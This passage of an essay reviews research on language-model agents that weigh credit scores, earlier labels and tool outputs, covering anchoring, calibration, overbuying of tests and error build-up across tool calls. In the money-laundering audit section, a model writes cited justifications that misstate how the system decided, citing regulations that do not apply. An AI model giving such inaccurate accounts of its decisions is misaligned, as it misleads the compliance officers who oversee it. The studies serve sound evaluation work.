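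If a loan file includes a letter showing that the applicant lost a job last week, a capable agent might well overrule a credit score calculated before that happened. But suppose the credit model predicts a 12% chance of default for each of a thousand applicants, and 18% of them default. No single file shows this error, because most of the applicants would repay at either rate. An agent that sees one application at a time can't detect the miscalibration, however capable it is. Someone has to collect recent default rates for similar borrowers and give them to the agent.

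The same audit shows how hard it is to get an independent opinion by hiding the score. With the score hidden from the language model that gave the verdicts, Llama 3.1 8B flagged every case. Qwen2.5 14B was more selective, but it still flagged legal transactions more often when their scores were high. The likely reason is that another language model had gathered the evidence and had seen the scores. It had investigated high-scoring cases differently, and the researchers could often use a statistical test to tell from the shape of the evidence whether the hidden score was high or low.

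In the complete system, the language model's verdict had little effect on which transactions were flagged. A fixed rule flagged any transaction linked to a wallet with a risk score of at least 0.90, and that rule accounted for about 94% of the chance that a case was flagged. Another component cancelled most of the language model's flags, all of which were false alarms. The language model still wrote a justification with citations for each verdict, and some of the regulations it cited didn't apply. A compliance officer who read those justifications would get a false idea of how the system made its decisions.

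### Earlier scores as anchors

An agent may also see an earlier score, such as last year's rating or another agent's verdict. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested this on language models grading text from 0 to 5. They told the models that each text was a revision and gave them its earlier score, which was really a random number below 4. Seven of eight models then gave lower grades on average than without this information. The drop ranged from 0.03 points for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Some of the drop may come from telling the models that the text was a revision, although this usually had less effect on its own.

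The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 real messages from a company's compliance system, using human judgements as the correct answers. An earlier classifier had got 222 of the messages wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did. For the other 219 messages, the researchers supplied a false earlier label. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly without a label, and it changed 17 of those answers to match the false one.

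A warning to ignore earlier scores removed the average loss of accuracy on the second group of messages, but it didn't reduce the shift in a test of numerical grading. Asking the model to reason step by step made that shift larger. When the agent doesn't need the old score, the dependable remedy is to leave it out of the prompt. A lender that wants one agent to review another's decisions should have the reviewer decide before it sees the original verdict. Given the money-laundering result, the lender should also give the reviewer evidence that the first agent didn't select.

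### Agents that know a predictor's record

These experiments mostly gave the agent no record of how often the tool had been right. Models can use such a record, and newer models use it better. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, showed models ten past predictions from a human expert and ten from an algorithm, together with the outcomes, and asked them to bet on one of the two predictors. One predictor was 90% accurate and the other 50%, and the algorithm was the better one in half of the trials. Models tested in 2024 bet on the algorithm too often, choosing it about 70% of the time when the task was to predict whether offenders would reoffend. Models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families, given the same test in January 2026, picked the better predictor more reliably, and their bias towards algorithms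 was small enough that it might have been due to chance.

Deciding when to check a predictor is harder than picking the better of two. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests seven models on 324 scenarios in which a model works with an unreliable partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, pay for a test or do the work itself. The scenarios state all the probabilities and costs, so the best choice at each step can be calculated. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 96.9% of scenarios. The other six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

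Many of the errors came from buying unnecessary tests. In 32 scenarios, buying a test was not the best first move, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought one in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one case, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 units and reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046. More than half of the unnecessary tests could not have reduced later costs.

Some models also rarely or never chose ordinary work for the information it would give them. In 15 scenarios, the best first move cost slightly more upfront but revealed how good the partner was, much like a trial loan. GPT-5.6 Sol chose it every time, Claude Sonnet 5 once and Claude Haiku 4.5 never. In seven matched pairs of scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 always paid for the information when it was available as an audit, but never chose the work that would have produced it as a by-product. A lender probably shouldn't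 expect an agent to come up with trial loans itself, and would do better to offer them as a separate action with a budget.

Chu and Huang also tested whether better probabilities lead to better decisions. In 24 of the scenarios, they gave the models the exact probability, given the evidence so far, that the partner was in each possible state. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight but made five new ones. These models made mistakes even with accurate probabilities, unlike the simulated agent in *2-Step Agent*, which reasoned perfectly from a false belief. A calibrated probability is therefore not enough if the agent can't do the arithmetic reliably. For a simple loan, the lender can avoid the problem by having ordinary code compare the score with the cutoff.

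### Errors over many tool calls

An agent that accepts a wrong result may use it in later calls. Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, studied how errors accumulate over T calls. They score each response's distortion from 0 to 1, based on missing or incorrect facts and differences in meaning, and sum the scores to get a total, D(T).

Their theorem assumes that the influence of an error fades. Each step multiplies it by β, which is less than 1, and each response directly affects at most B later queries. If βB is also less than 1, then with probability of at least 1 − η

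D(T) − average D(T) ≤ (1 + C) × √(2T × ln(1/η)), where C = α/(1 − βB)

and α, which is at most 1, limits how strongly an error affects later steps to begin with. The total itself can grow in proportion to T, but its departures from the average grow only with the square root of T. Over a long run, the agent's total error should therefore be fairly predictable.

In experiments with small language models, distortion grew steadily, by about 0.5 per call, in chains of 10 to 60 calls. With ten calls and η at 5%, the right-hand side of the theorem is at least 7.7, even if errors don't affect later steps. The average total distortion for ten calls was about 5 and the highest possible is 10, so the theorem rules out nothing at that length. It becomes informative only for much longer chains.

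The researchers recommend that an agent return to an authoritative source about every nine steps. That figure follows from the assumption that an error's influence fades with each step. If β is 0.7, about 4% of the influence remains after nine steps (0.7⁹).

The assumption is questionable for an agent that keeps notes, because a misread payslip figure, once it is in the notes, affects the twentieth step as much as the second. UProp and LProp try to track this kind of uncertainty inherited from earlier steps. The tools in the experiments returned fixed, stored responses, so the results don't cover tools whose errors vary from call to call.

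Yang and colleagues ran a harsher test with only two tools. Six models had to retrieve a fact and then use it in a calculation. When the tools returned correct results, the models got more than 98% of the tasks right. When the researchers falsified both results, accuracy fell to between 20% and 26%. A good average over many calls would do little to help a lender if the agent made its one important mistake just before approving a loan.

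### Tests with real scores

None of these experiments gave a language-model agent a real credit score and compared its decisions with what borrowers later did. The money-laundering audit comes closest, but its four language models were old and fairly small by late-2026 standards. The newer models in the other studies worked with search results, track records or invented scenarios, and stronger models have since appeared. GPT-5.6 Sol's good results suggest that today's best agents might not simply repeat a score, but the tests of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 with false search results leave this uncertain.

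In forecasting research, it is also unclear whether language models adjust predictions better than people do. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that revises a statistical forecast through a restricted set of actions, each backed by evidence. The idea comes from companies where planners adjust sales forecasts for promotions and other events that the model doesn't account for, sometimes introducing bias or overreacting. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), reports mixed evidence for such agents and notes that removing the language model can leave accuracy unchanged or even improve it.

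A lender could do part of the missing test itself by running a few hundred old applications through the agent, each several times with different scores, and checking whether the decision ever depends on anything else in the file. This needs no new loans, and it works as well for applicants the lender declined, because it measures the agent's behaviour rather than the borrower's.

It is harder to find out whether the agent is right to overrule a score, because the lender sees repayment only on the loans it makes, a problem known as selective labels. If the agent wrongly declines applicants whom the cutoff would have approved, the lender won't discover those mistakes unless it makes some of the loans anyway.
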